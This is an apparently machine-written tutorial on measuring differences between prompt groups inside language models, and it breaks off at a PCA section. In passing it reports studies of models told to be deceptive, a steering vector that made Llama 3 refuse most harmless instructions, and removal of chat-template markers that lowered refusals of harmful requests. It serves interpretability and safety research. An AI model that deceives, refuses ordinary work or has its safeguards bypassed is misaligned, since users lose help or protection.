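# Comparing groups of prompts inside a language model, layer by layer: centroid distances, PCA and t-SNE

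## What is compared when two groups of prompts are compared inside a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes its prediction in stages, called layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers that anyone with a copy of the model can record. To compare two groups of prompts, a researcher collects two sets that differ in one respect, such as requests for help with a crime and requests for help with housework, and runs both through the model. The researcher then compares the numbers recorded at each layer to find where the two sets differ and by how much. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Safety researchers use it to study harmful requests, deceptive answers and refusals.

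### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for one token as

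h(l) = h(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l. Many papers call the same thing the residual stream, or simply the activation.

The hidden state is a running sum. In a model with 32 layers, the last hidden state is the starting vector plus 64 contributions, two from each layer. Anything an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The summed vector also tends to get longer with depth, as *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out, so transformers need a rescaling step inside each layer.

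Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A prompt of 14 tokens therefore produces 14 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, or about 1.8 million, and most studies keep only a small part of them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives hidden-state widths of 3,584 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,120 for two larger ones.

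### Contrastive groups

Contrastive groups are two or more sets of prompts that differ in one behaviour or property and, ideally, in nothing else. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tried to limit other differences between harmful and harmless questions. They had a commercial chat model write the questions in pairs that share a verb, such as "How to dispose of evidence after committing a crime?" and "How to dispose of recyclable materials properly?" They removed pairs in which the same model refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and sampled for similar length. The 100 harmful questions average 14.0 tokens and the 100 harmless ones 13.8.

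*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts that contain the same question but different instructions about honesty. One group opens with "You are an honest AI assistant and must always be truthful" and asks for a correct verdict, true or false, on a statement such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." The other opens with "You are a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive" and asks for an incorrect verdict on the same statement.

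A third contrast is between prompts the model refuses and prompts it accepts, and both can be harmless. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 3 refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless finance question with an alarming verb. Their accepted group includes everyday instructions from the public dataset Alpaca, like "Give three tips for staying healthy".

The last contrast differs from the first two because it describes the model's response rather than the input. A researcher can label a prompt "harmful" or "deceptive instruction" before the model runs, but can label it "refused" only afterwards, and that label can change between models or between sampled responses. Zheng and colleagues sampled 20 responses to every question and coloured the same points twice, once by harmfulness and once by how often the model refused.

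How much the labels "harmful" and "refused" differ depends on the model. Without any added safety instruction, mistral-instruct-v0.1 complied with 65% of the harmful questions, while llama-2-chat complied with none of them and refused 4% of the harmless ones. For llama-2-chat, switching from "harmful" to "refused" therefore changes the grouping of at most four of the 200 prompts, so a plot of that model on those prompts could not show which label the groups follow.

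With deception too, what the prompt asks for can differ from what the model does. Under the deceptive instruction, the share of correct verdicts on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Mistral-7B. Long and colleagues are not quite consistent about how they score the deceptive condition, but the figures make most sense if "correct" means agreeing with the facts. If so, Mistral's "deceptive" group consists largely of true answers given despite an instruction to lie.

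Some studies filter out responses that don't match their intended labels. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) compares altruistic with non-altruistic responses, and uses a second model to rate each response from 0 to 100 for altruism. It keeps a pair only if the response meant to be altruistic scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50. This makes the labels more reliable, but limits the data to prompts on which the instruction worked.

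### From prompts to an array of numbers

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026), a study of detectors for unsafe prompts, describes the common version of the extraction in a few lines, and most other studies vary it only in detail.

1. Choose the prompts and decide how to label them.
2. Put each prompt into the model's chat template, the fixed frame of special markers that shows where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins.
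3. Run the model over the prompt, without training it.
4. At every layer, store the hidden state at one chosen token position (or an average over several).
5. Measure the distances between the groups at each layer, and draw the groups in two dimensions with a linear projection (PCA) or a nonlinear one (t-SNE).

Each prompt yields a table with one row per layer and one column per dimension. Stacking the tables gives an array of prompts by layers by dimensions. For 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 200 × 32 × 4,096, or 26,214,400 numbers. At two bytes each, they take up about 52 megabytes, which any laptop can hold. A single layer is a slice with 200 rows and 4,096 columns, so it has about twenty times as many dimensions as prompts.

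The chat template in step 2 changes the model's behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed the markers that follow the user's text, the refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2-7B. Hidden states from prompts with and without the template were therefore produced under different experimental conditions. Tsatsos deliberately left the template out so that a base model and the chat model built from it would receive exactly the same tokens. He lists as a limitation that the chat models then ran outside their usual format.

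### Which token to read

Most of the judgement is in step 4, the choice of which token's hidden state to compare. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from that state. This choice has some experimental support. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) replaced hidden states from harmful prompts with hidden states from harmless ones, one token at a time, and the replacement had by far the largest effect among the final tokens. The same experiments suggest that no single token carries the whole effect.

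When a prompt is placed in a template, "last token" can mean either the last token of the user's own text or the last marker of the template, a few tokens later. Both positions are at or after the end of the request, but Zhao and colleagues found that prompts group by different properties at each. Readers therefore need to know which position a paper used, and "the last token" alone doesn't tell them.

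Other studies use tokens from the response. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, computed three versions (the mean over the prompt tokens, the mean over the response tokens, and the last prompt token) and used the response mean in their experiments. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) uses the last generated token. For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) records one hidden state just before the reasoning starts and another just before the final answer, using 300 benign and 300 harmful prompts.

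A reading taken from the response comes after the model has begun to act, so it may reflect the behaviour more directly. It also reflects the words of the response, and a refusal uses very different words from a recipe. A detector that has to stop a request before the model answers can use only the prompt positions.

### Before or after normalisation

In most current models, each layer makes a rescaled, or normalised, copy of the hidden state before attention and another before the MLP. A researcher can store either the hidden state itself or a normalised copy, and the choice can greatly change the measured distances. For example, the two-number hidden states (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. Leaving aside the learned weights applied afterwards, both vectors become about (0.85, 1.13), and the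 distance between them is zero.

The choice between measuring before and after normalisation may matter less in practice than this suggests, at least for some uses. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained classifiers to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The best score was 0.7755 before normalisation and 0.7741 after it, and the two versions differed by more than 0.015 only at the deepest points of the network. But the classifiers can compensate for most of the effect of normalisation through the weights they learn. A plain distance between two averages has no weights to adjust, so these results do not show that the choice is unimportant for such distances.

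The widely used transformers library from Hugging Face can return the hidden states of all layers in one list. Tsatsos checked the Llama and Qwen2 code and found that every entry is the raw running sum except the last, which the library returns after the final normalisation. A sudden jump or drop at the last layer of a distance plot may therefore be due only to this normalisation. The first entry is the token's vector before any layer has processed it, so a 32-layer model yields 33 entries, and papers differ on whether they count layers from 0 or from 1.

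### Centroids, linear probes and AUROC

Nearly every study uses the same three tools, and a two-dimensional example is enough to illustrate them. Suppose three harmful prompts have the hidden states (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 2) at some layer, and three harmless prompts have (0, 2), (0, 1) and (3, 3).

The centroid of a group is the mean of its hidden states, taken coordinate by coordinate. Here the harmful centroid is (4, 2) and the harmless centroid is (1, 2). The arrow from the harmless centroid to the harmful one is the difference, (4, 2) − (1, 2) = (3, 0).

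A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and uses the total as a score for one label. Training sets the weights, usually by logistic regression. The simplest alternative, which needs no training, is to use the difference between the two centroids as the weights. In the toy case, this ranks the prompts by their first coordinate. With both methods, the score depends only on the hidden state's position along one direction, so two hidden states that differ only at right angles to that direction get the same score.

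AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC) measures how well such scores rank the prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the toy case, the harmful prompts score 2, 4 and 6 and the harmless ones 0, 0 and 3. Of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, only 2 against 3 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy is lower, because a threshold at 2.5, halfway between the centroids, classifies four of the six prompts correctly. Tsatsos reports an AUROC of 0.908 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B that separates unsafe from safe prompts written with the same alarming words.

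### What researchers want from the comparison

One aim is to find where in the network a distinction arises. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learns a direction for harm at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measures how closely the last token's hidden state aligns with it. For harmful prompts, the alignment stays near zero up to about layer 8, then rises steadily through the middle layers. For benign prompts, it shows no steady drift.

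Another is to choose a layer for a detector. Tsatsos scores every layer on prompts held out from the fitting, keeps the best one, and repeats this on eight overlapping portions of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B the winning layer ranged from 12 to 23, so the best layer can vary widely even within one model and one dataset. Sim and Park combine all layers instead of choosing one, which raises the average AUROC over nine models from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955.

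The arrow between the centroids also has a use of its own. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of it to the hidden states while the model runs, and watches whether the behaviour changes:

h′(l) = h(l) + α · v(l)

where v(l) is the difference between the two centroids at layer l and α sets the strength. With α = 1 in the toy case, the harmless prompt at (0, 2) moves to (3, 2), and the harmless group as a whole moves until its centroid sits on the harmful one. Wu and Henriksson use α = 2 at a layer about halfway up the model to make it write in the manner of a chosen character trait. Zhao and colleagues added the difference between harmful and harmless centroids at layer 9 of Llama 3 while it processed harmless instructions, and the model refused 94% of them.

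## How are the distance between groups and the spread within them measured?

Comparing two groups at a layer requires a measure of the distance between them and a measure of the spread within each. There are several of each kind, and the choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. To illustrate, group A has four prompts with hidden states (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and group B has four with hidden states (5, 0), (7, 0), (5, 2) and (7, 2). Each group forms a square with sides of length 2, and B is A moved five units to the right. The centroids are μA = (1, 1) and μB = (6, 1).

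Variances in this section are calculated by dividing by the number of prompts, n. Many programs divide by n − 1 instead, which matters only for small groups like these.

### Centroid distance and the difference-in-means direction

The centroid distance is the length of the arrow from one centroid to the other:

D = ‖μB − μA‖

In the example, D is 5. Dividing the arrow by its length gives the difference-in-means direction, v = (μB − μA) / D, which here is (1, 0). A linear probe with weights v gives a hidden state h of d numbers the score v · h, which is the projection of h on that direction. The average score of group B exceeds that of group A by exactly D, because averaging a group's scores gives the same result as scoring its centroid. A paper that reports the "gap along the direction" is therefore reporting the centroid distance.

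D has no natural scale. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, compared social media posts about self-harm with other posts in four small models. D ranged from 3.1 for Llama 3.2-1B on one dataset to 6,767 for Gemma-3-4B on another, about 2,200 times as large. After they divided D by the spread, the Llama value was slightly larger, at 1.26 against 1.18 for Gemma.

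D also leaves out overlap altogether, and it comes out too large on average when the groups are small and the dimensions many.

### Cosine similarity and the shared offset

Many papers compare centroids by the angle between them instead:

cos(μA, μB) = (μA · μB) / (‖μA‖ ‖μB‖)

In the example, the cosine similarity is 7 / (√2 × √37) = 0.81, an angle of about 36 degrees. The lengths of the two vectors cancel, which helps if length has no meaning. But the angle depends on the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, and the two groups don't determine where that point should be.

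Suppose we add 100 to the first coordinate of all eight hidden states. The distances between prompts and all the Euclidean measures in this section stay the same. However, the centroids move to (101, 1) and (106, 1), so the angle between them shrinks to less than 0.03 degrees and their cosine similarity becomes 0.9999999. Hidden states in real models often share a large common component like this, so two groups can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 between their centroids and still not overlap at all.

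An offset can also change which group a prompt is assigned to. Zhao and colleagues assign a test instruction to the group whose centroid has the higher cosine similarity with the instruction's hidden state. A prompt at (3, 1) lies 2 from μA and 3 from μB, but its cosine similarity is 0.89 with μA and 0.99 with μB, so this rule puts it in group B. After the shift by 100, the same rule puts it in group A. Scores such as the one in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the cosine between a prompt's hidden state and a harm direction, have the same problem. With (1, 0) as the direction, the two centroids score 0.71 and 0.99 before the shift and both above 0.9999 after it.

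Subtracting the mean of all prompts from every hidden state removes the offset, but it also makes the cosine between the two centroids useless. The two centred centroids always point in exactly opposite directions, so their cosine is −1 however far apart the groups are. Cosine similarity is safer for comparing two difference-in-means directions, for example from two datasets, because subtracting one centroid from the other has already cancelled any offset.

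### Spread within a group

Three measures are common:

- The mean distance to the centroid is the average of ‖h − μ‖ over the group. In the example, every member lies √2 = 1.41 from its centroid.
- The mean pairwise distance is the average of ‖h − h′‖ over all pairs of members. Each square has four pairs at distance 2 and two at distance 2.83, so the mean is 2.28.
- The trace of the covariance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. Both coordinates have variance 1 here, so the trace is 2.

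The covariance matrix Σ is a table of d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. The trace is the sum of the diagonal, which equals the mean squared distance to the centroid. Because the distances are squared, outliers have a strong effect on the trace. If one prompt in a hundred lies ten times as far out as the rest, the mean distance rises by 9% and the trace by 99% (ignoring the small shift in the centroid).

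All three add up the spread in every direction, so they don't show how it is shaped. If a group in a large model has variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, the trace is 4,096 and a typical member lies 64 from the centroid, although it lies only about 1 away along any one line. Much of the disagreement between the measures below comes from this.

### How the total variance divides

The spread of all prompts taken together splits exactly into a part within the groups and a part between them. *A Harmonic Mean Linear Discriminant Analysis for Robust Image Classification* (2016) writes this as S_t = S_b + S_w, where the three matrices hold the total, between-group and within-group scatter. In terms of average squared distances, the rule reads:

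prompt to overall centroid = prompt to own centroid + own centroid to overall centroid

The overall centroid of the example is (3.5, 1). The average squared distance to it is 8.25, of which 2 is within the groups and 6.25 between them.

The between-group variance of 6.25 depends only on D, the distance between the centroids. With two groups of equal size, each centroid lies D/2 from the overall centroid, so the between-group variance is (D/2)² = D²/4. All of it lies along the line joining the centroids. The total variance along that line is 7.25, the sum of 6.25 between the groups and 1 within them. At right angles to the line, there is only the within-group variance of 1.

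When the groups differ in size, the between-group part of the variance is p(1 − p)D², where p is the share of prompts in one group and D is the distance between the centroids. With the same centroids but nine harmless prompts for every harmful one, it falls from the 6.25 of equal groups to 2.25. An unbalanced dataset can therefore make a distinction look minor as a share of total variance.

### Fisher ratio and signal-to-noise ratio

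The Fisher ratio divides the between-group part by the within-group part, but papers define it in two ways. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, uses tr(S_b) / tr(S_w), which allows any number of groups. In the example this is 50/16 = 3.1, since the study sums over prompts and does not average. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) and *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), both about false statements by language models, use a form for two groups:

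F = D² / (tr ΣA + tr ΣB)

This gives 25/4 = 6.25. With equal groups, it is always twice the other version, so two papers can report figures that differ by a factor of two for the same geometry. Xu uses the two-group form in *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* and calls it the signal-to-noise ratio.

*Hallucination Basins* treats a high F as a sign that a straight boundary can separate the groups. A high ratio supports that, because the variance along any one line cannot exceed the trace. But a low ratio is not evidence that the groups overlap. For example, if two groups have variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions and their true centroids are 5 apart, F is only 25/8,192, or about 0.003. Yet along the line between the centroids, the groups are five standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. F is small because nearly all of the denominator comes from the other 4,095 dimensions, which add nothing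 to the distance.

In a milder case, Xu compared a small Llama model's refusals of harmful requests with responses in which it complied. The signal-to-noise ratio peaked at 0.275, but a detector built on hidden-state distances at the same layer had an AUROC of 0.960 on held-out responses. The AUROC is uncertain because the test set had only 14 complying responses, but the two figures are compatible.

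### Cohen's d along the difference-in-means direction

Cohen's d avoids the problem of the other dimensions by looking only along the line between the centroids. Every hidden state becomes a score s = v · h, and the gap between the average scores goes over the typical standard deviation of the scores within a group:

d = (mean of s in B − mean of s in A) / √((σA² + σB²) / 2)

The scores in the example are 0, 2, 0, 2 for group A and 5, 7, 5, 7 for group B. The gap between the means is 5 and each standard deviation is 1, so d = 5. (This d is unrelated to the number of dimensions, which is also usually written d.) Sim and Park omit the division by 2 inside the root, which makes every value smaller by a factor of √2 and gives 3.54 here.

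Cohen's d can be converted to AUROC if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance. The formula is AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d of 2 to 0.92.

Two stretched versions of the example, both with centroids still at (1, 1) and (6, 1), show what d detects and the Fisher ratio does not.

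In the tall pair, the squares become ten times as tall. Group A is (0, −9), (2, −9), (0, 11), (2, 11), and group B is the same four points moved five to the right. In the wide pair, the squares become ten times as wide. Group A is (−9, 0), (11, 0), (−9, 2), (11, 2), and group B is again the same points moved five to the right.

The tall and wide pairs both have a centroid distance of 5 and a trace of 101, so they have the same Fisher ratio, 0.12. But in the tall pair, d is 5 and a vertical line at 3.5 separates the groups perfectly. In the wide pair, d is 0.5, no vertical line separates the groups, and the first coordinate ranks the prompts with an AUROC of only 0.75.

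### Mahalanobis distance and the best direction

The difference-in-means direction is not always the best line to look along. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring the centroid distance in units of the spread in each direction:

Δ = √((μB − μA)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μB − μA))

Σ is now the covariance within the groups, pooled across both. *On the trace ratio method and Fisher's discriminant analysis* (2022) gives the usual estimate, which divides by the number of prompts minus the number of groups. With that divisor, the example's Δ would be 4.33 instead of 5. Δ is 5 for the tall pair and 0.5 for the wide pair, the same as Cohen's d, because those groups stretch exactly along or across the line between the centroids.

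Cohen's d and Δ differ when the groups are stretched diagonally to the line between their centroids. For example, if the centroids are still 5 apart along the first coordinate, and within each group both coordinates have variance 13 and their covariance is 12, the groups are long and thin and lie diagonally side by side. Cohen's d is then 5/√13 = 1.39, but Δ is 3.61. If the groups are normal, the AUROC is 0.84 along the difference-in-means direction and 0.995 along the best direction, Σ⁻¹(μB − μA). Here the best direction points along (13, −12), across the narrow side of the groups.

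*HalluTracer* (2026) includes the general result that Δ² is the highest Fisher ratio along any single direction. According to *Emotion2Skill* (2026), the error of the best linear classifier depends only on the Mahalanobis distances when the groups are normally distributed with a common covariance. But that paper uses the simpler ratio of traces, and justifies it by assuming that the groups spread equally in all directions. The tall and wide pairs show how much that assumption matters.

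Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found a gap of this kind in real data. On one of their datasets, linear probes reached nearly the same AUROC in Gemma-3-4B (0.969) and Llama 3.2-3B (0.972), but Cohen's d was 1.18 in Gemma and 2.08 in Llama. For normally distributed groups, a d of 1.18 would mean an AUROC of about 0.80. They conclude that Gemma spreads its self-harm signal over many directions. This can't fully explain the gap, because the difference-in-means direction already adds up weak signals from all coordinates. The probe can do much better than that direction only if the within-group spread is uneven, as in the slanted example, or if a few extreme posts inflate the standard deviation without much affecting the ranking.

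Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a far more extreme case in *Convergent Evolution*. They trained several kinds of model with about 300 million parameters, took the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 before any layer had processed them, and grouped them by last digit. The group centroids were more widely spread in an LSTM, an older kind of network, than in a transformer trained on the same text. But the highest Fisher ratio along any direction was roughly 100 times smaller in the LSTM, and a linear probe for the last digit did no better than chance. The transformer's probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

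Fu and colleagues also prove that no distance between centroids, however large, guarantees that a linear classifier can beat chance by any worthwhile margin. In a version of their construction for even and odd numbers, the even numbers lie at positions 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on along a line, and the odd numbers at 1, 11, 21, 31 and so on. The centroids are 1 apart, but the groups interleave, so no single cut separates them. Multiplying every position by a million puts the centroids a million apart but leaves the points in the same order.

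Why doesn't everyone report Δ, then? Computing it requires the inverse of Σ, and 200 prompts in two groups give a covariance matrix of rank at most 198. In 4,096 dimensions such a matrix has no inverse. Researchers can first reduce the number of dimensions, or they can blend Σ with a matrix that has equal spread in every direction:

Σ′ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr Σ / d) I

where d is again the number of dimensions and I is the identity matrix. At λ = 1 the correction disappears and Δ becomes a rescaled centroid distance. At small λ, Δ relies heavily on directions in which 200 prompts happen to vary little. Two studies with different λ can get quite different values from the same hidden states.

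A direction tuned to one set of prompts may also fit other sets badly. Sim and Park measured the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, in units of spread, on the benchmarks used for fitting and on three harder benchmarks that were not. For the boundary of a trained linear classifier, the separation fell from 2.80 on the fitting benchmarks to 0.85 on the harder ones. For the difference-in-means direction, it was much lower to begin with but fell less, from 1.06 to 0.95. It is safer to fit any direction on some prompts and measure the separation on others.

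*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) proves that a linear map, such as a projection onto fewer dimensions, can never raise the covariance-corrected Fisher ratio, but such a map can raise the ratio of traces. Dropping the second coordinate of the tall pair raises F from 0.12 to 12.5, although the projection adds no information. So a Fisher ratio computed after a projection does not describe the full space.

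### Silhouette score and the clustering indices

The silhouette score works with distances between individual prompts and needs no centroid. For each prompt, a is the mean distance to the other members of its own group and b is the mean distance to the members of the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For the prompt at (0, 0), a is 2.28 and b is 6.17, so its score s is 0.63. The prompt at (2, 0) is closer to group B, so its b is only 4.25 and its score is 0.46. By symmetry, each of the other six prompts has one of these two scores, and the average over all eight is 0.55. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes a score near zero as minimal separation and a negative score as overlap.

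That reading is reasonable for compact, rounded groups but fails for long ones. The tall pair has an average silhouette of −0.09, even though a straight line separates its two groups perfectly, and the wide pair scores −0.10. The silhouette can also mislead in high dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example with centroids 5 apart, two points typically lie 90.51 apart if they belong to the same group and 90.65 apart if they don't. The silhouette is therefore only about 0.0015, although the AUROC is 0.9998. A silhouette close to zero at some layer is thus weak evidence that the model fails to distinguish the groups there.

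The score is more informative when it is used to compare two labellings of the same hidden states, because the dimensions and overall spread are then the same for both. *LASA* (2026) computes it twice at every layer for prompts in several languages, once grouping them by language and once by meaning. If the score for meaning overtakes the score for language, that is informative about the layer even when both scores are small.

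The silhouette also depends on whether it is computed from the full hidden states or from a reduced version of them. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, studied 60 statements from a personality questionnaire. They computed the silhouette after reducing each hidden state to two dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method related to t-SNE. The score tended to fall in the deeper layers, while linear probes on the full hidden states remained accurate. This silhouette measures separation in the two-dimensional projection, and the probe results suggest that the projection lost information the hidden states still contained.

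Two older indices come from cluster analysis, where their usual job is to help choose among possible groupings of unlabelled data. The Davies–Bouldin index for two groups adds their mean distances to the centroid and divides by the centroid distance. Here it is (1.41 + 1.41) / 5 = 0.57, and lower values mean better separation. (With more than two groups, it takes the worst neighbour of each group and averages.) The Calinski–Harabasz index is

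CH = (between-group sum of squares / (k − 1)) / (within-group sum of squares / (N − k))

for k groups and N prompts in all. In the example it is 50 / (16/6) = 18.75.

This last index is just the Fisher ratio tr(S_b) / tr(S_w) multiplied by (N − k)/(k − 1), so it grows with the size of the dataset. Entering every prompt of the example twice raises it from 18.75 to 43.75 without moving a single point. It can compare layers on a fixed set of prompts, but not two datasets of different size. Neither index tells much that the Fisher ratio does not, and both miss the difference between the tall and the wide pair:

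| Measure | Original squares | Tall pair | Wide pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid distance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mean distance to centroid | 1.41 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| Mean pairwise distance within a group | 2.28 | 14.03 | 14.03 |
| Trace of each group's covariance | 2 | 101 | 101 |
| Fisher ratio F | 6.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Davies–Bouldin (lower is better) | 0.57 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 18.75 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
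| Silhouette | 0.55 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Cohen's d along the difference in means | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC along the difference in means | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

### Groups that share a centroid

Two groups can also differ even when they have the same centroid. Let group C be (−2, −2), (4, −2), (−2, 4) and (4, 4). Its centroid is (1, 1), the same as group A's, but its members lie 4.24 from the centroid, compared with 1.41 for A's members. The centroid distance and the Fisher ratio are zero, and there is no difference-in-means direction to project on. No straight line separates the groups, because A sits inside C, but a circle of radius 3 around the shared centroid does. Something similar could happen with prompts if one group came from a single template and the other from many sources.

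Detecting such a difference takes a measure that compares whole distributions. The energy distance compares the typical distance between the groups with the typical distances inside them:

E = 2 × mean ‖a − b‖ − mean ‖a − a′‖ − mean ‖b − b′‖

The symbols a and a′ run over one group and b and b′ over the other, and the averages include each prompt paired with itself. For A and B, the result is 2 × 5.21 − 1.71 − 1.71 = 7.00. For A and C, it is 2 × 4.36 − 1.71 − 5.12 = 1.89, which is well above zero even though the centroids coincide.

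The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has the same structure but replaces distance with a similarity k, often k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²):

MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

MMD² depends on the width σ. For A and B, it is 1.12 with σ = 2 and 0.06 with σ = 20, and it cannot exceed 2. σ is often set to the median distance between prompts, but a width that suits one layer may be far too small at another.

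With unlimited data, both measures are zero only if the two distributions are identical. A positive value doesn't show what differs, and longer prompts or more varied wording in one group could be enough to produce one.

### Scoring a single prompt

A detector needs a score for one new prompt rather than a summary of two groups. The centroid margin is the prompt's distance to one centroid minus its distance to the other:

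m(h) = ‖h − μA‖ − ‖h − μB‖

A negative margin means that the prompt lies nearer to A. For the prompt at (3, 1), the margin is 2 − 3 = −1. A prompt at (3, 11) lies equally far along the line between the centroids but 10 units to the side of it, and its margin is only 10.20 − 10.44 = −0.24. The projection v · h gives both prompts the same score of 3. The margin and the projection always agree on which side of the midpoint a prompt falls, but they can rank prompts differently. The margin always stays between −D and D.

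A margin of zero is a fair boundary only if the groups are about equally spread out. Otherwise, members of the wider group often lie nearer to the other group's centroid than to their own.

The k-nearest-neighbour margin replaces each centroid with the k closest members of the group. With k = 2, the prompt at (3, 1) is on average 1.41 from its two nearest neighbours in A and 2.24 from those in B, so its margin is −0.82. Sim and Park use k = 8 and cosine distance, while Xu uses k = 5 and Euclidean distance. The method can follow groups of any shape. For the nested groups A and C, the centroid margin is zero for every prompt, but a prompt near a corner of C still has its closest neighbour in C.

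A drawback is that the score depends on how densely each group fills its region. Xu used 526 refusals as reference points but only 33 complying responses, which were also more scattered. New complying responses lay on average 2.98 from their own group and 2.91 from the refusals, so a cut-off at zero would work badly. The ranking could still be good because new refusals lay only 1.33 from the other refusals, which gave them different margins from the complying responses.

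Local neighbours may also transfer less well to new kinds of prompt. In Sim and Park's experiments, detectors that used only k-nearest-neighbour margins reached an AUROC of 0.942 on familiar benchmarks, against 0.883 for centroid margins. On the three harder benchmarks left out of the fitting, centroid margins did better, at 0.837 against 0.789.

### Which measure answers which question

For two labelled groups, the most useful set to report at each layer is the centroid distance, the trace of each group's covariance, and Cohen's d on prompts that played no part in fixing the direction. A reader can work out the Fisher ratio from the distance and the traces, and d shows whether the groups overlap along the line between them. Other questions call for other measures:

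| Question | Measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the group averages? | Centroid distance | Has no fixed scale and leaves out overlap |
| Do the groups overlap along the line between their averages? | Cohen's d, or AUROC of the projections | Another direction may separate them better |
| How well could the best linear classifier separate them? | Mahalanobis distance, or a linear probe on held-out prompts | Needs many prompts, or a choice of λ |
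| Do the groups form compact, distinct clusters? | Silhouette score or Fisher ratio | Can be near zero for separable groups in many dimensions |
| Do the groups differ in any way, including spread? | Energy distance or MMD | Does not identify the difference |
| Do two difference-in-means directions agree? | Cosine similarity | Unreliable for hidden states with a shared offset |
| Which group does a new prompt resemble? | Centroid margin, or neighbour margin for irregular groups | Zero may be the wrong cut-off |

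## What does a PCA plot of the groups show, and what can it hide?

Most studies use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot hidden states, which have thousands of coordinates, in two dimensions. PCA finds the plane on which the data spread out most and projects every point onto it. Projection never increases distances, so groups that are far apart in the plot are at least as far apart in the full space. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence that groups are close together, because they may differ in a direction that the plane leaves out.

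### How PCA works

The two squares from the previous section, with centroids at (1, 1) and (6, 1), are enough to follow the calculation.

1. Centre the data. Subtract the mean of all eight prompts, (3.5, 1), from every hidden state. The prompt at (0, 0) becomes (−3.5, −1).
2. Form the covariance matrix of the centred data. The first coordinate has variance 7.25, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.
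3. Find the eigenvectors of the matrix, the unit vectors v for which Σv = λv. The number λ is the variance of the data along v. The eigenvector with the largest λ is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Here they are (1, 0) with λ = 7.25 and (0, 1) with λ = 1.
4. Project. A prompt's position on a component is v · (h − mean), so the prompt at (0, 0) lands at −3.5 on the first component and −1 on the second.
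5. Report the explained variance, which is each λ divided by the sum of them all. The first component explains 7.25/8.25, or 88%.

None of these steps uses the labels. The researcher colours the points only after PCA has fixed the plane. This makes a visible separation more convincing, because PCA is not designed to produce one. But PCA also does not favour the direction in which the groups differ.

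In the tall pair from the previous section, the first component completely hides the separation between the groups. The groups are still 5 apart along the first coordinate, but the variance along the second is 100, so the first component is vertical and explains 93% of the variance. Both groups have two prompts at −10 and two at 10 on that component, so they coincide, even though a vertical line separates them in the full space.

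### When the groups appear in the plot

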